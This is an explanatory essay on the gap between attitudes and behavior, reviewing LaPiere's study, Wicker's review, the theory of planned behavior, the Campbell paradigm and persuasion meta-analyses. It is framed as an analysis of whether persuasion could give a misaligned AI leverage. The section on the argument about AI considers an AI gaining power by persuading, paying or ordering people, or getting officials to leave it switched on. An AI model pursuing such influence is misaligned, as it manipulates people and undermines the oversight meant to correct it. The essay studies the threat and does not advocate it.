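# The gap between changed attitudes and changed behavior as a limit on influence

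## What is the attitude–behavior gap, and why might it limit influence?

The attitude–behavior gap is the difference between what people say they favor and what they do. The term also covers cases where attitudes change more than behavior, as when a campaign wins many people over to a policy but few of them act on it. Social psychologists have studied the gap since the 1930s, in areas including racial prejudice, cheating in class and attendance at union meetings. An AI system that tried to gain power by persuading people would need some of them to act, so persuasion may work poorly if agreement seldom leads to action.

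### Agreeing, intending and going

An attitude is a person's overall evaluation of something, such as a ban on new coal mines. Researchers usually measure it by survey, perhaps by asking how strongly someone supports the ban on a scale from one to seven. *Attitude theory and measurement in implementation science* reports that psychologists applied the word to a wide variety of concepts and argued over its meaning for much of the twentieth century. Louis Thurstone and others held as early as the 1920s that evaluation was its distinctive feature, but the debates waned only in the last few decades of the century. Thurstone paired statements with numbered answers so that he could score a person's favor or disfavor.

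Suppose that supporters of the ban hold a march on Saturday. If the woman decides to go, that decision is an intention, and actually going is a behavior. The gap can arise before the intention, if she strongly supports the ban but hates crowds, or after it, if she plans to go but stays home because of rain. Her attitude toward going to the march may also differ a good deal from her attitude toward the ban. Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues (2021) base much of their account in *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* on this distinction between evaluating a thing and evaluating an act.

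Persuasion means changing someone's attitude or belief by communication, as when a leaflet convinces a woman that the mines should not open. Compliance means doing what another party wants, whatever the reason. She complies with the organizers if she turns up to their event, whether the leaflet convinced her, a friend dragged her along or somebody paid her. Obedience is compliance with an instruction from someone whose authority she accepts, such as her union's leader. If she already agreed and a phone call got her to go, the organizers have mobilized her without persuading her.

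So persuasion and compliance can each occur without the other. Much of the dispute over how far an AI could influence events depends on this distinction.

### LaPiere's letters and visits

The classic demonstration of the gap came from Richard LaPiere, a sociologist at Stanford. Between 1930 and 1932 he traveled widely across the United States with a young Chinese couple, at a time when anti-Chinese prejudice was strong. *Attitudes and Behaviour*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Frankfurt, reports that they stopped at 251 places (67 hotels, auto camps or tourist homes and 184 restaurants or cafés) and were turned away once, at an auto camp. It also reports that LaPiere thought the welcome was warmer than usual in 72 of the restaurants and cafés.

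Six months after each visit, he sent the establishment a questionnaire asking whether it would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 said no, nine were unsure and one said yes. Replies from 128 places the party had never visited were almost the same, with 113 refusals, 14 unsure and one yes, so the visits themselves probably hadn't caused the refusals.

LaPiere's 1934 result does not prove that attitudes have nothing to do with conduct, though readers have often taken it that way, because the letters and the visits measured different things. The person who answered the letter may not have been the person at the desk, an objection that Ajzen and colleagues credit to Dillehay. The letter also asked about a whole "race", while the clerk met a well-dressed, smiling couple who spoke unaccented English and were usually accompanied by LaPiere, who was white.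 His presence does not explain everything, since staff served the couple 31 times when he was absent. Turning away customers in person also loses a sale and risks a scene, while writing "no" on a form does neither. Frymier and Nadler (2017), in *The Relationship Between Attitudes and Behaviors*, suggest that politeness or the wish for money may have outweighed prejudice at the counter.

Calling the result an *attitude*–behavior gap raises a further problem. LaPiere asked owners what they would do, not how they evaluated Chinese guests, so his letter measured intention, as Ajzen and colleagues point out. They call a failure to do what one said one would do "literal inconsistency", and distinguish it from "evaluative inconsistency", where a general like or dislike fails to match a particular act. LaPiere himself thought of an attitude as a tendency to act, and Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in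 *Attitudes versus actions*, argue that the discrepancy he found was between that tendency and what a questionnaire records. On this reading, he was attacking questionnaires, which fits his remark, quoted by Sechrest (2010) in *Not all attitudes are created equal*, that measured attitudes are "seldom more than a verbal response to a symbolic situation".

Ajzen and colleagues describe a 2012 study that found the same pattern. Howerton, Meltzer and Olson asked bed-and-breakfast owners for honeymoon bookings. Owners contacted by email declined or ignored men in same-gender couples more often than men in heterosexual couples, but a different sample of owners, contacted by phone, accepted every request.

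In these studies, people agreed to more in person than they did in writing. LaPiere's clerks, for example, went along with a request that their establishments rejected on paper. The march is the reverse case, in which people express support and then stay home. Both are gaps between attitudes and behavior, but they have opposite implications for anyone who wants something done.

### Putting numbers on the gap

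Later researchers measured the relation between attitudes and behavior across many people. They report it in several units, four of which recur in this literature. Most of the examples use invented figures for the march.

- The correlation, r, runs from –1 to 1 and shows how closely two things go together, with 0 for no relation. Attitudes toward other social groups, for instance, predict discriminatory behavior at an r of 0.32, a pooled figure cited in *How Affectively-Based and Cognitively-Based Attitudes Drive Intergroup Behaviours*.
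- The standardized effect, d, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of scores within the groups. If leaflet readers average 5.3 on the seven-point support scale, non-readers average 5.0 and the spread is 1.5, then d is 0.2.
- The percentage point is the unit for a difference between two percentages. If 20% of the supporters who got a reminder march, against 10% of those who did not, the difference is 10 percentage points.
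- The odds ratio compares the odds of an event in two groups, where the odds are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In the reminder example the odds are 1 to 4 and 1 to 9, so the odds ratio is 2.25.

A correlation of 0.32 between attitudes and behavior leaves most of the variation in behavior unexplained, but it can still help predict who will act. Suppose half of a town favors a ban and half of the town marches for it. A correlation of 0.32 would then mean that 66% of those in favor march, compared with 34% of everyone else. Effects measured in different units are also hard to compare. If a leaflet moves attitudes by a d of 0.2 and turnout by two percentage points, we can't tell whether it moved turnout less until both effects are on a common scale.

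### Wicker's review

In 1937, Corey ran one of the first studies to follow LaPiere's, and he avoided its worst flaw by measuring attitudes and behavior in the same people. He measured students' attitudes toward cheating, then let them score their own tests. He found virtually no correlation between their attitudes and how much they cheated. Ajzen and colleagues counted at least 45 studies published by the late 1960s that compared attitudes with observed behavior, and most of the results were discouraging.

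Allan Wicker reviewed such work in 1969. According to Frymier and Nadler, his review covered 42 studies on subjects that included race, jobs and breastfeeding. A few of the correlations between attitudes and behavior reached 0.60, but Wicker wrote that they were "rarely above .30, and often are near zero". Their average was about 0.15, according to the Frankfurt slides. He concluded that there was little evidence for stable underlying attitudes that shape both what people say and what they do. This caused something of a crisis in social psychology, because social psychologists had more or less defined their field as the study of attitudes.

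Kelman objected in 1974 that Wicker had relied on experiments and neglected surveys, where the link between attitudes and behavior was much stronger. People's attitudes toward candidates, for example, closely match their votes. Others blamed mismatched measurement. Many of the early studies used a broad attitude, such as a white student's view of Black Americans in general, to predict a single unusual act, such as whether the student would sign a petition for longer library hours after seeing a Black person sign it. Davidson and Jaccard showed in 1979 how much the wording of the attitude question matters. They asked 244 women about birth control and then recorded who used the pill over the next two years. Pill use correlated at 0.08 with the women's attitude toward birth control in general, and at 0.57 with their attitude toward using the pill during those two years.

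This makes Wicker's average much less discouraging. Kraus later pooled 88 studies and found a mean correlation of 0.38 between attitudes and behavior. The gap remains, though, because the organizers of a march usually persuade people to support the cause, and that broad attitude is a poor predictor of any single act, such as attending the march.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

People who cite "the gap" may mean any of three things, and the evidence for each is different.

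Wicker claimed that attitudes predict behavior weakly. His claim concerns the attitudes people already hold, such as whether an organizer can predict who will march by knowing who favors a ban. A correlation can answer that question without showing whether persuading someone to favor the ban would make them more likely to march.

Changing people's attitudes may change their behavior to a lesser degree, and this claim needs its own evidence. Festinger (1964) made this point in *Behavioral Support for Opinion Change*, five years before Wicker's review. He accepted that existing attitudes relate to behavior at least to some extent, but after a long search with many helpers, he found only three studies that had changed people's opinions and then checked their behavior.

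In one study, Maccoby and colleagues gave half of a group of mothers a pamphlet that argued for starting toilet training at 24 months. Among the 68 mothers who had begun training within the year, those who read the pamphlet at first raised their preferred starting age by 2.3 months, and six months later it was still 1.6 months above the original. Yet they began training only 1.2 months later than the age they had originally preferred, while mothers who never saw the pamphlet began 2.0 months later than theirs. In another study, foremen valued consideration toward their workers more highly after a two-week course, but on the job they showed no consistent difference from foremen who had not attended.

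Festinger's third case is less clear-cut than he made it sound. Janis and Feshbach gave high school students lectures on dental care that varied in how frightening they were. The most frightening lecture left 76% of its hearers worried about their teeth and gums, compared with 46% for the mildest, but only 28% of its hearers reported taking up more of the recommended habits, compared with 50% for the mildest. More worry did not go with more reported change, but only 22% of the students who heard no lecture reported such a change, so the lectures may have changed behavior in some other way. Festinger suspected that the students had merely learned what to say.

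Three small studies can't establish much, as he acknowledged. He guessed that a new opinion fades unless something in the person's surroundings changes to support it. The studies do show that an observed link between attitude and behavior doesn't mean that changing the attitude will change the behavior. A woman who has marched for years may favor the ban partly because she has marched, with friends, and someone persuaded by a leaflet doesn't have that history.

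The remaining claim is that demanding behavior is harder to change than easy behavior. Signing a petition takes ten seconds, a march takes a Saturday, and chaining oneself to a digger may end in arrest. One leaflet probably wouldn't affect all three equally. Ajzen and colleagues offer indirect evidence for the claim, citing a 2005 analysis of 466 effect sizes by Wallace, Paulson, Lord and Bond in which attitudes correlated less with difficult behaviors than with easy ones. But a behavior that is hard to predict from attitudes may still be easy to change. The same analysis found lower correlations where social pressure to act was high, as with finishing high school. Strong pressure can get people to act whatever they think, in which case a low correlation would suggest that outsiders can change the behavior rather easily.

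### The argument about AI

The case for treating the gap as a limit on AI influence uses all three claims. It concerns leverage, meaning the power that an agent gains over events through what other people do for it or allow. The agent that people worry about most is a misaligned AI, a system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. The argument runs:

1. To gain leverage, an AI needs people to act.
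2. Persuasion mainly moves attitudes.
3. Attitudes move action only weakly, and costly action most weakly of all.
4. So persuasion yields an AI little leverage.

Premise 1 depends on what a misaligned AI would need from people. The definition of leverage includes what people *allow*, and not objecting takes almost no effort. The premise would be demanding if an AI needed people to enlist en masse, but much less demanding if it needed officials to leave it switched on.

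Experiments can test premise 2 where researchers have let an AI persuade people and then recorded donations, signatures or other acts alongside survey answers. The premise would also be weakened if messages can change behavior without changing minds, as the Friday night phone call does. Most of the human evidence concerns premise 3. It covers why people fail to act on their attitudes, how much behavior changes when experimenters change attitudes, and what happens to votes, spending, enlistment, protest and violence when opinions shift.

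The conclusion that a weak effect on behavior gives little leverage assumes that the aim requires many people. If a message to a million people raised their attendance at the march by a tenth of a percentage point, the effect would be weak, but it would add a thousand marchers. That would be enough for an aim that requires three people or a thousand, but not for one that requires half the country.

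The conclusion also covers only persuasion. People may obey an authority that has not convinced them, and they may obey an AI, whether or not they know it is one. They also do many things for money. If an AI can give orders or pay people, it could still get them to do what it needs even if all three premises are true.

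## Why do people not act on their attitudes?

A woman might support a ban on new coal mines but miss a march in support of it. The best-known explanation for this kind of gap is the theory of planned behavior, in which beliefs lead to intentions and intentions lead to action. According to a rival account, the Campbell paradigm, most of the gap between attitudes and behavior is not an inconsistency.

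### From belief to intention to act

The social psychologist Icek Ajzen proposed the theory of planned behavior in 1985, building on his work with Martin Fishbein. In his theory, three things shape the woman's intention to march.

- Her attitude toward going depends on what she expects to come of it. Each expected outcome counts according to how likely she thinks it is and how good or bad she finds it. If she doubts that the march will stop any mine and feels sure of a cold afternoon, she may think poorly of going while caring a great deal about the cause.
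- The perceived norm is her sense of whether the people who matter to her want her to go.
- Perceived control is her belief about whether she can go, given her job, her children and the trains.

The theory adds these up, with a weight (w) for each that researchers estimate separately for each act and population:

intention = w₁ × attitude + w₂ × norm + w₃ × control

Suppose each score runs from –3 to 3 and the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. She likes the idea of going (2), her family disapproves (–2) and she is unsure about the trains (0). Her intention is then 0.4, barely above neutral. A speech that raised her attitude to the maximum would raise her intention only to 0.9, because her family would still disapprove. In the last step, intention leads to action only if she really does have control, so a cancelled train would keep her at home however determined she is.

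Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, pooled results from six meta-analyses of studies that measured attitudes or intentions first and behavior later. Attitudes correlated with intentions at 0.51, intentions with behavior at 0.42, and attitudes with behavior at 0.30. If attitudes affected behavior only through intentions, the last correlation should be about 0.21 (0.51 × 0.42), so attitudes seem to affect behavior in other ways too. To examine change in behavior, Conner and Norman also controlled for past behavior. Attitudes and intentions then both predicted less, and attitudes added almost nothing to what intentions already predicted, which fits the theory that attitudes affect behavior through intentions.

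### The principle of compatibility

An attitude predicts an act best when the two match in target, action, context and time, which Ajzen and Fishbein called the principle of compatibility. This is why support for a cause only weakly predicts a particular act in its favor. "I support the ban" matches Saturday's march only in its target, while "I would like to march against the mines in town this Saturday" matches it in all four respects. The contraceptive pill study described earlier is the standard illustration of the principle.

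Whether a person with a favorable attitude toward a cause acts on it on a given occasion also depends on things like the weather, the company and the distance. Over many acts, these other influences tend to cancel out, so a broad attitude can still predict how much a person does for the cause overall.

Researchers often measure intentions that don't match the behavior they record. Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the cross-section*, describe studies that ask people whether they intend to exercise regularly and then count their weekly minutes of moderate or vigorous activity. Some of the people who seem not to follow through in such a study may have done just what they intended.

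Some attitudes toward the same act predict behavior better than others. Conner and Norman cite a meta-analysis in which judgments of whether an act is pleasant correlated with behavior at 0.30, while judgments of whether it is useful or healthy correlated at 0.19. A leaflet that argues a march is worthwhile may therefore persuade fewer people to attend than one that makes it sound enjoyable.

### People who intend to act and don't

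Some people intend to act but don't, such as those who plan to join a march and then stay home. Others act without having intended to, perhaps joining the march because a friend turned up at the door. Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, report that the first group, whom they call "inclined abstainers", is mainly responsible for the gap between intention and behavior.

By one estimate, people carry out about half of their intentions. For physical activity, Jekauc and colleagues cite a 2013 meta-analysis by Rhodes and de Bruijn in which 46% of those who intended to exercise did not. This percentage leaves out people who exercised without having intended to, so it doesn't measure how often a friend at the door can get someone to go. Most of this research also concerns health behaviors such as running, which people can put off until the next day, unlike a march.

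Some people forget to act. In an experiment by Einstein and colleagues that Sheeran and Webb describe, 8% of young, healthy participants forgot to do what they had intended after a five-second delay, and 24% forgot when something else divided their attention. Others remember but have not prepared. Someone who strongly intends to use a condom may not have bought any, and someone who intends to join a march may discover only that morning that they needed to book the coach.

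People are also less likely to act on their attitudes when doing so is difficult, and the same act is harder for some people than for others. Conner and Norman report that intentions predict health behavior less well among people in deprived circumstances, perhaps because these people have less time and money to do what they intend.

People are more likely to act on an intention when they have some experience of the act, because they know what it involves. But with enough repetition the act becomes a habit, triggered by familiar surroundings, and intention matters less. Someone who spends every Saturday at the football may be on the way to the stadium before he remembers the march he meant to join.

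Competing goals can keep people from acting on even a strong intention. Drivers who meant to drive safely did so less after experimenters primed them with the goal of moving fast. Sheeran and Webb also describe patients who fully intended to attend a psychotherapy appointment but were more likely to miss it if they were worried about it.

### Intentions and attitudes that do not last

People's intentions have often changed by the time they can act. Conner and Norman describe a study by Conner and Godin (2007) in which intentions correlated with behavior at 0.60 among people with relatively stable intentions and at 0.27 among those with less stable ones. Of the many conditions researchers have tested, the stability of an intention most consistently affects whether people act on it.

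People's intentions can vary widely from day to day. In one study that Jekauc and colleagues cite, 71% of the variation in daily intentions to exercise was within the same person across days, and the rest was between people. A survey on Monday may therefore be a poor guide to a person's intentions on Saturday. Jekauc and colleagues also point out that a correlation across people need not hold within any one of them. Keen people may march more than lukewarm people, yet a given woman may be no more likely to march in a week when she feels keener. A persuader who tries to make her keener is relying on the relation within a person, but most studies have measured only the relation across people.

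Stability matters for attitudes as well. Psychologists call an attitude strong if it lasts, resists challenge and guides thought and action. They have proposed many signs of strength, including certainty, knowledge, moral conviction and the importance a person attaches to the issue. Conner and colleagues tested eight such signs on protective behavior during the COVID-19 pandemic. Tested separately, six of them identified people whose attitudes better predicted their behavior. When the researchers tested all eight together and accounted for how stable each person's attitude was, only importance still made a difference. A new attitude may be as favorable as a long-held one, but it has not had time to prove stable.

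These findings qualify the theory of planned behavior but do not refute it, since Ajzen and Fishbein always required that the intention stay the same until the time to act. Other results fit the theory less well. It implies that people who feel in control should act on their intentions more reliably, but reviews have found only mixed support for this, perhaps because people misjudge how hard an act will be. In experiments that changed attitudes, intentions accounted for only part of the resulting change in behavior, so some of the influence must bypass deliberate decisions.

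### The Campbell paradigm

The psychologist Donald Campbell suggested in 1963 that we can tell how strongly someone holds an attitude by the obstacles they will overcome for it. Florian Kaiser and others revived the idea in 2010 and named it after him. *Attitudes and Defaults Save Lives and Protect the Environment Jointly and Compensatorily* (Kaiser, Arnold and Otto, 2014) argues that behavior depends only on the strength of a person's attitude and the difficulty of the act. Effort, time, money and the disapproval of others all add to the difficulty.

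On this view, answering a survey is itself an act, and a very easy one. A man who ticks "strongly support" but skips the march is consistent, because his attitude is strong enough for the tick but too weak for the march. He would be inconsistent if he marched but refused to tick the box. LaPiere's hotels fit the same pattern, since refusing guests on paper took less prejudice than refusing them at the desk.

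The paradigm puts this into a formula:

ln(p / (1 – p)) = θ – δ

Here p is the probability that a person performs an act, θ (theta) is the strength of her attitude, and δ (delta) is the cost of the act. The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds that she acts. When attitude and cost are equal, she has a 50% chance of acting. Solving for p gives p = 1 / (1 + e^–(θ – δ)).

This example uses a woman whose attitude has a strength of 1 and three acts with invented difficulty scores. The last column shows what would happen if a persuader raised the strength of her attitude to 2.

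| Act | Cost (δ) | Chance of acting at θ = 1 | Chance of acting at θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing a petition | –1 | 88% | 95% |
| Marching on Saturday | 2 | 27% | 50% |
| Chaining herself to a digger | 5 | 2% | 5% |

Within each column, her attitude is the same and only the difficulty of the act differs. The persuader multiplies her odds of doing each act by about 2.7, but the probability rises by 23 percentage points for the march, seven for the petition and three for the digger. Reducing the difficulty of an act by one unit would have the same effect as raising her attitude by one.

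About 90% of people are registered organ donors in countries where they must opt out, compared with about 10% where they must opt in. Kaiser and colleagues attribute this gap to how difficult it is to become a donor under each system, and argue that people who opt in hold much stronger attitudes than those who merely fail to opt out.

### Objections to the paradigm

Campbell worried that his idea was circular. If we infer that someone has a strong attitude because they marched, we can't then use that attitude to explain the march. The worry still applies because, according to *Environmental Attitudes in 28 European Countries Derived From Atheoretically Compiled Opinions*, researchers in this tradition typically measure environmental attitudes by asking people what they have done. Kaiser and Wilson (2019), in *The Campbell Paradigm as a Behavior-Predictive Reinterpretation of the Classical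 Tripartite Model*, reply that the circularity disappears if researchers measure the attitude with one set of acts and use it to predict a different set.

Kaiser and Wilson used survey data from the 1984 US presidential election to test whether 44 answers about Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale predicted how people later said they had voted. Knowing those attitudes raised the chance of correctly identifying a person's reported vote from 58% to 88%. Kaiser and Wilson count this against the compatibility principle, since a broad attitude predicted a single act. But an attitude toward Reagan is already close to a vote for him. The comparison also covered only people who reported voting for one of the two men, and voting for either is about equally difficult, so it shows little about how attitudes and difficulty combine.

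The formula also gives each act a single cost for everyone in a society, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that deprived people have more trouble carrying out their intentions. Researchers estimate an act's cost largely from how few people perform it, so "costly" can mean little more than "rare".

Researchers disagree most sharply over whether attitudes matter less when an act is difficult. The formula implies that they don't, because it adds the effects of attitude and difficulty. Kaiser and Schultz pooled data from 3,338 people and found that environmental attitudes predicted behavior about equally well whatever the difficulty, with a correlation of 0.54. However, they excluded acts that fewer than 5% or more than 95% of people performed, and the most demanding acts, such as risking arrest, would often fall below 5%.

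*When and how pro-environmental attitudes turn into behavior* (Wyss, Knoch and Berger, 2022) reports an experiment in which 1,536 participants each made 25 choices between a cash bonus that came with carbon emissions and no bonus with no emissions. One choice, drawn at random, took effect, and the researchers controlled real emissions by buying and retiring European emission certificates. Participants' pro-environmental attitudes predicted their choices less well when the bonus was larger, and better when the emissions were larger or the participant had more self-control.

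The stakes were small, at most a dollar for most participants, but the result agrees with the analysis by Wallace and colleagues, in which attitudes correlated less with difficult behavior. The two camps may disagree partly because they measure the effect of attitudes differently. In the table above, the same rise in attitude increases the probability of joining the march by 23 percentage points and that of the digger action by three, even though the formula gives attitudes the same weight in both. Attitudes can therefore seem to matter less for a very difficult act when we count percentage points, but not when we compare odds.

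### What people tell surveys

Both theories rely on what people say about themselves, and people have reasons to flatter themselves. A chapter published by Hot or Cool, a sustainability think tank, suggests that concern for the environment has become fashionable enough that people overstate how much it affects their choices. The gap looks wider than it is if people exaggerate their attitudes while researchers observe their behavior, but narrower if they exaggerate both their attitudes and their good deeds on the same questionnaire.

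Careless or random answers also make the link between attitudes and behavior look weaker than it is. If the true correlation is 0.50 but random error makes up 30% of the variation in each measure, researchers would observe a correlation of 0.35.

Even when people's answers are perfectly accurate, an attitude that correlates weakly with a behavior may still matter to it. Kaiser and Brüggemann (2025), in *Uncovering the relevance of reasons for behavior*, point out that people do the same thing for different reasons. If half of the people at a march for a ban came for the company, support for the ban will predict attendance poorly, even though it may be what brought the other half.

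### A persuader who cannot change the costs

Suppose a persuader can change what people think of the ban but can't shorten the journey, improve the weather or remove the risk of arrest.

According to the theory of planned behavior, persuading people to support the ban will do little to raise turnout at Saturday's march, because their attitude toward the ban is separate from their attitude toward marching. The persuader would do better to argue for going. Even then, disapproving relatives or doubts about the trains may keep people's intention to go weak, and perhaps half of those who do intend to go will not turn up. Persuasion should work best on people whose friends already approve and who can easily go.

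The Campbell paradigm implies that stronger support for the ban will make people more likely to do anything that serves it, including things the persuader never mentioned. The number of people acting will grow most for acts they are already close to performing. To give the woman in the table an even chance of chaining herself to the digger, the persuader would have to raise her attitude from 1 to 5, which would multiply her odds by about 55. A rise from 1 to 2 would still leave her very unlikely to do it, but among a thousand supporters like her, it would increase the expected number who do from 18 to 47. If Wyss and colleagues are right that attitudes matter less as acts get harder, the increase would be smaller.

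## How much does behavior change when attitudes are changed?

Festinger's search turned up only three studies of whether changing attitudes changes behavior. Researchers have since run many more experiments on the question, mostly about health, and reviewers have pooled the results. On average, people's behavior changed too, but less than their attitudes or intentions did. It changed about four-fifths as much in one review and a third as much in another.

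### What a correlation leaves out

In studies that controlled for past behavior, Conner and Norman's average correlations with later behavior fell from 0.30 to 0.14 for attitudes and from 0.42 to 0.22 for intentions. A woman who runs every week may like running partly because she runs, so some of the simple correlation between attitude and later behavior reflects habit. The lower figures may be somewhat too low, because people usually report past and later behavior in the same way, which makes the two look more alike than they are.

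A correlation is also a poor guide for a persuader because people's existing attitudes differ by far more than a leaflet can change them. If the correlation of 0.30 came entirely from the effect of attitudes on behavior, raising everyone's attitude by a d of 1 would raise behavior by a d of 0.30. But in a review cited by Conner and Norman, 70 interventions based on theories like the theory of planned behavior changed attitudes by an average d of only 0.24. That would change behavior by a d of 0.07 (0.24 × 0.30), or less if habits or friends account for part of the correlation.

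### What the experiments found

In an experiment, researchers choose at random who receives the message, so any earlier differences in habits or friends between those who receive it and those who don't are due to chance. Conner and Norman describe an experiment in which Hillhouse and colleagues gave a booklet on indoor tanning to some female students who tanned and not to others. A month later, the students who got the booklet had a less favorable view of tanning than those who didn't, and six months later they were tanning less often.

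Four reviews pool experiments of this kind. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) combined 47 tests in which researchers had changed people's intentions. *The impact of changing attitudes, norms, and self-efficacy on health-related intentions* (Sheeran, Maki and colleagues, 2016) included 87 interventions that had changed attitudes. *Experimental evidence for the intention-behavior relationship in the physical activity domain* (Rhodes and Dickau, 2012) covered only exercise, while *Effective techniques for changing physical activity and healthy eating intentions and behaviour* (McDermott, Oliver and colleagues, 2016) covered exercise and diet. All four included only experiments that had produced a statistically significant change in attitudes or intentions, meaning one that chance alone would seldom produce.

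| Review | Evidence | Change in attitude or intention (d) | Change in behavior (d) | Behavior change as a share of the first change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webb and Sheeran | 47 tests | Intention, 0.66 | 0.36 | 55% |
| Sheeran, Maki and colleagues | 87 interventions | Attitude, 0.47 | 0.38 | 81% |
| Rhodes and Dickau | 11 studies | Intention, 0.45 | 0.15 | 33% |
| McDermott and colleagues | 29 interventions | Intention, 0.64 | 0.41 | 64% |

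Most of these experiments changed behavior by more than the correlations imply, whereas they should have changed it by less if a correlation exaggerates what a persuader can do. Multiplying the change in attitude of 0.47 by the correlation of 0.30 gives an expected change in behavior of 0.14, but the actual change was 0.38. For Webb and Sheeran's tests, the same calculation gives 0.28, against an actual 0.36. Only the exercise studies changed behavior by less than expected, with 0.15 against 0.19.

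Random error in the surveys explains some of this, but even if it made up 30% of the variation in people's answers, the expected 0.14 would rise only to about 0.20. The interventions probably also changed behavior in ways that had little to do with the attitudes the researchers measured.

### Programs that did more than persuade

Webb and Sheeran also found 15 experiments that had failed to change intentions significantly. According to Conner and Norman, these experiments changed intentions by a d of just 0.07 but behavior by 0.20. Taken at face value, this means more than half of the 0.36 change in behavior in the successful experiments might have occurred with almost no change in intention.

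Changes in intention seem to affect behavior. Across the experiments in Webb and Sheeran's meta-analysis, the size of the change in intention correlated with the size of the change in behavior at 0.57, and Rhodes and Dickau found a similar correlation of 0.50. But the experiments weren't randomly assigned to succeed or fail at changing intentions. A well-run program may strengthen people's intentions and separately make it easier for them to act, which would produce the same correlation.

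Most of these programs used much more than argument. The 29 interventions that McDermott and colleagues reviewed used an average of five techniques each. Eighteen had people plan their actions, 17 had them set goals and 15 had them keep track of what they did. The technique closest to ordinary persuasion was telling people about the general consequences of a behavior. Interventions that did this changed intentions more than others did, but did not reliably change behavior more. None of the 22 techniques that McDermott and colleagues could test had a significant positive effect on behavior, although 29 interventions are too few to separate the effects of 22 techniques well.

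The 0.20 may also be inflated. Someone who has just spent a month in an exercise program may report more exercise than she did. And an experiment that changes neither intentions nor behavior is hard to publish, so the published experiments that failed to change intentions may be the ones that happened to find a change in behavior.

The figures in the table are probably too high for a persuader who can only talk, because they measure the combined effect of making the case for running and helping people plan their runs.

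### Why exercise changed so little

The interventions in the 2016 review changed behavior two and a half times as much as those in Rhodes and Dickau's studies, though the first set changed attitudes about as much as the second changed intentions (0.47 and 0.45). This seems odd at first, since intentions should be closer to actions than attitudes are.

The kind of behavior probably explains much of this. Exercise takes effort, people have to keep doing it, and nearly half of those who intend to exercise don't. The 2016 review covered a wider range of acts, including cancer screening, which people do only occasionally, and checking one's own blood pressure to manage an illness. According to Conner and Norman, changing attitudes had larger effects on these kinds of behavior than on preventive behaviors that people perform often, such as eating well. The effects were also larger when the aim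 was to get people to do more of something rather than less.

McDermott and colleagues compare exercise and diet more fairly, because they applied the same methods to both. Intentions changed by 0.57 for exercise and 0.79 for healthy eating, a difference that could be due to chance. Behavior changed by 0.29 for exercise, about half as much as intentions, and by 0.59 for healthy eating, about three-quarters as much.

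The rest of the difference may arise because Rhodes and Dickau had little evidence. *Intervention Studies Examining the Intention-Behavior Relationship with Physical Activity*, an appendix to their review, lists 11 studies with a median of 201 participants and a minimum of 37. An average over so few people could easily be quite inaccurate.

Long delays before measuring behavior do not explain the gap in the 11 exercise studies. The median wait was four weeks, and only three studies waited more than about 11 weeks, the point after which Webb and Sheeran found weaker effects. The National Cancer Institute in the United States likewise notes that intentions tend to predict behavior less well after a few months.

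Exercise is not always so hard to change. Conner and Norman cite a 2019 review of attempts to change how people feel about exercise, such as whether they find it pleasant. Those feelings changed by an average of 0.43 across 32 studies, and exercise changed by an average of 0.38 in the 14 studies that also recorded it. The gap between the two averages is not exact because they come from different sets of studies. But they suggest that people who come to enjoy exercise will do more of it, which fits the earlier finding that judgments of pleasantness predict behavior better than judgments of usefulness.

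### From effect sizes to numbers of people

An organizer needs further assumptions to convert a d of 0.36 into a number of extra marchers. Suppose everyone in a town has some degree of readiness to march, readiness follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, and everyone above a certain threshold marches. If half the town marches, the threshold is at the average. If 5% march, it is 1.64 above the average, and if 1% march, it is 2.33 above.

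Now suppose that a campaign raises everyone's readiness by d. The share who march becomes:

new share = Φ(Φ⁻¹(old share) + d)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. For an act that 5% of people perform, Φ⁻¹(0.05) is –1.64. Adding 0.36 gives –1.28, and Φ(–1.28) is about 10%. The table also includes the smaller effect from the exercise studies.

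| Share acting before | Share acting after a d of 0.15 | Share acting after a d of 0.36 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56% | 64% |
| 5% | 6.7% | 10% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 2.5% |

With a d of 0.36, the share of people who perform the common act rises by 14 percentage points, and the share who perform the rarest act rises by 1.5. But the number who perform the rarest act rises to two and a half times its original level, while the number who perform the common act rises by just over a quarter. In a city of 100,000, about 1,500 more people would perform the rarest act.

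The bottom row depends heavily on the assumptions. With the Campbell paradigm's formula instead of the bell curve, an equivalent shift would raise 1% to 1.9% rather than 2.5%. The calculation also assumes that the campaign moves everybody equally. If it moves mainly lukewarm people, the average change could still be 0.36 while hardly anyone new crosses a high threshold. Finally, it assumes that a d of 0.36 applies to a rare, demanding act. The exercise and diet programs asked people to eat better or walk more, which is far less demanding than something only one person in a hundred would do.

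### Which experiments the reviews count

The reviews left out experiments that failed to change attitudes or intentions, so they show how much behavior changes when persuasion works, not how often it works. McDermott and colleagues excluded 28 reports because the intervention did not significantly change intentions, and kept 25. The 70 interventions mentioned earlier changed attitudes by 0.24, about half the 0.47 in the review that kept only successes. If behavior still changed four-fifths as much as attitudes, the effect on behavior would be about 0.19. The share of the town performing an act would then rise from 50% to 58%, or from 1% to 1.6%.

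Including only studies that significantly changed intentions also makes the gap look wider than it is. With 50 people in each group, a difference in intentions is statistically significant only if d is about 0.4 or more. An intervention with a true effect of 0.3 therefore gets into the review only when chance has inflated the result. Chance need not also inflate the effect on behavior, which researchers measure separately, so some of the drop from 0.66 for intentions to 0.36 for behavior may come from how the reviewers chose studies.

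Publication bias works the other way. If journals prefer experiments that changed behavior, the published average effect on behavior will be too high, and the true gap will be wider than it looks. It is unclear how large this bias is here, but it can be large. Conner and Norman cite a 2022 reanalysis of research on nudges (small changes to how choices are presented) that found no evidence of any effect after correcting for publication bias.

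Self-reports are another weakness. All 11 of the exercise studies relied on participants' own accounts of their activity. So did an experiment by Norman and colleagues, in which students who had received messages against binge drinking before starting university reported drinking less during their first six months there. Yet Webb and Sheeran found that changes in intention typically had larger effects when researchers measured behavior objectively. The 2016 review found larger effects on behavior in experiments with better randomization and blinding, so weak methods don't seem to explain the effect either.

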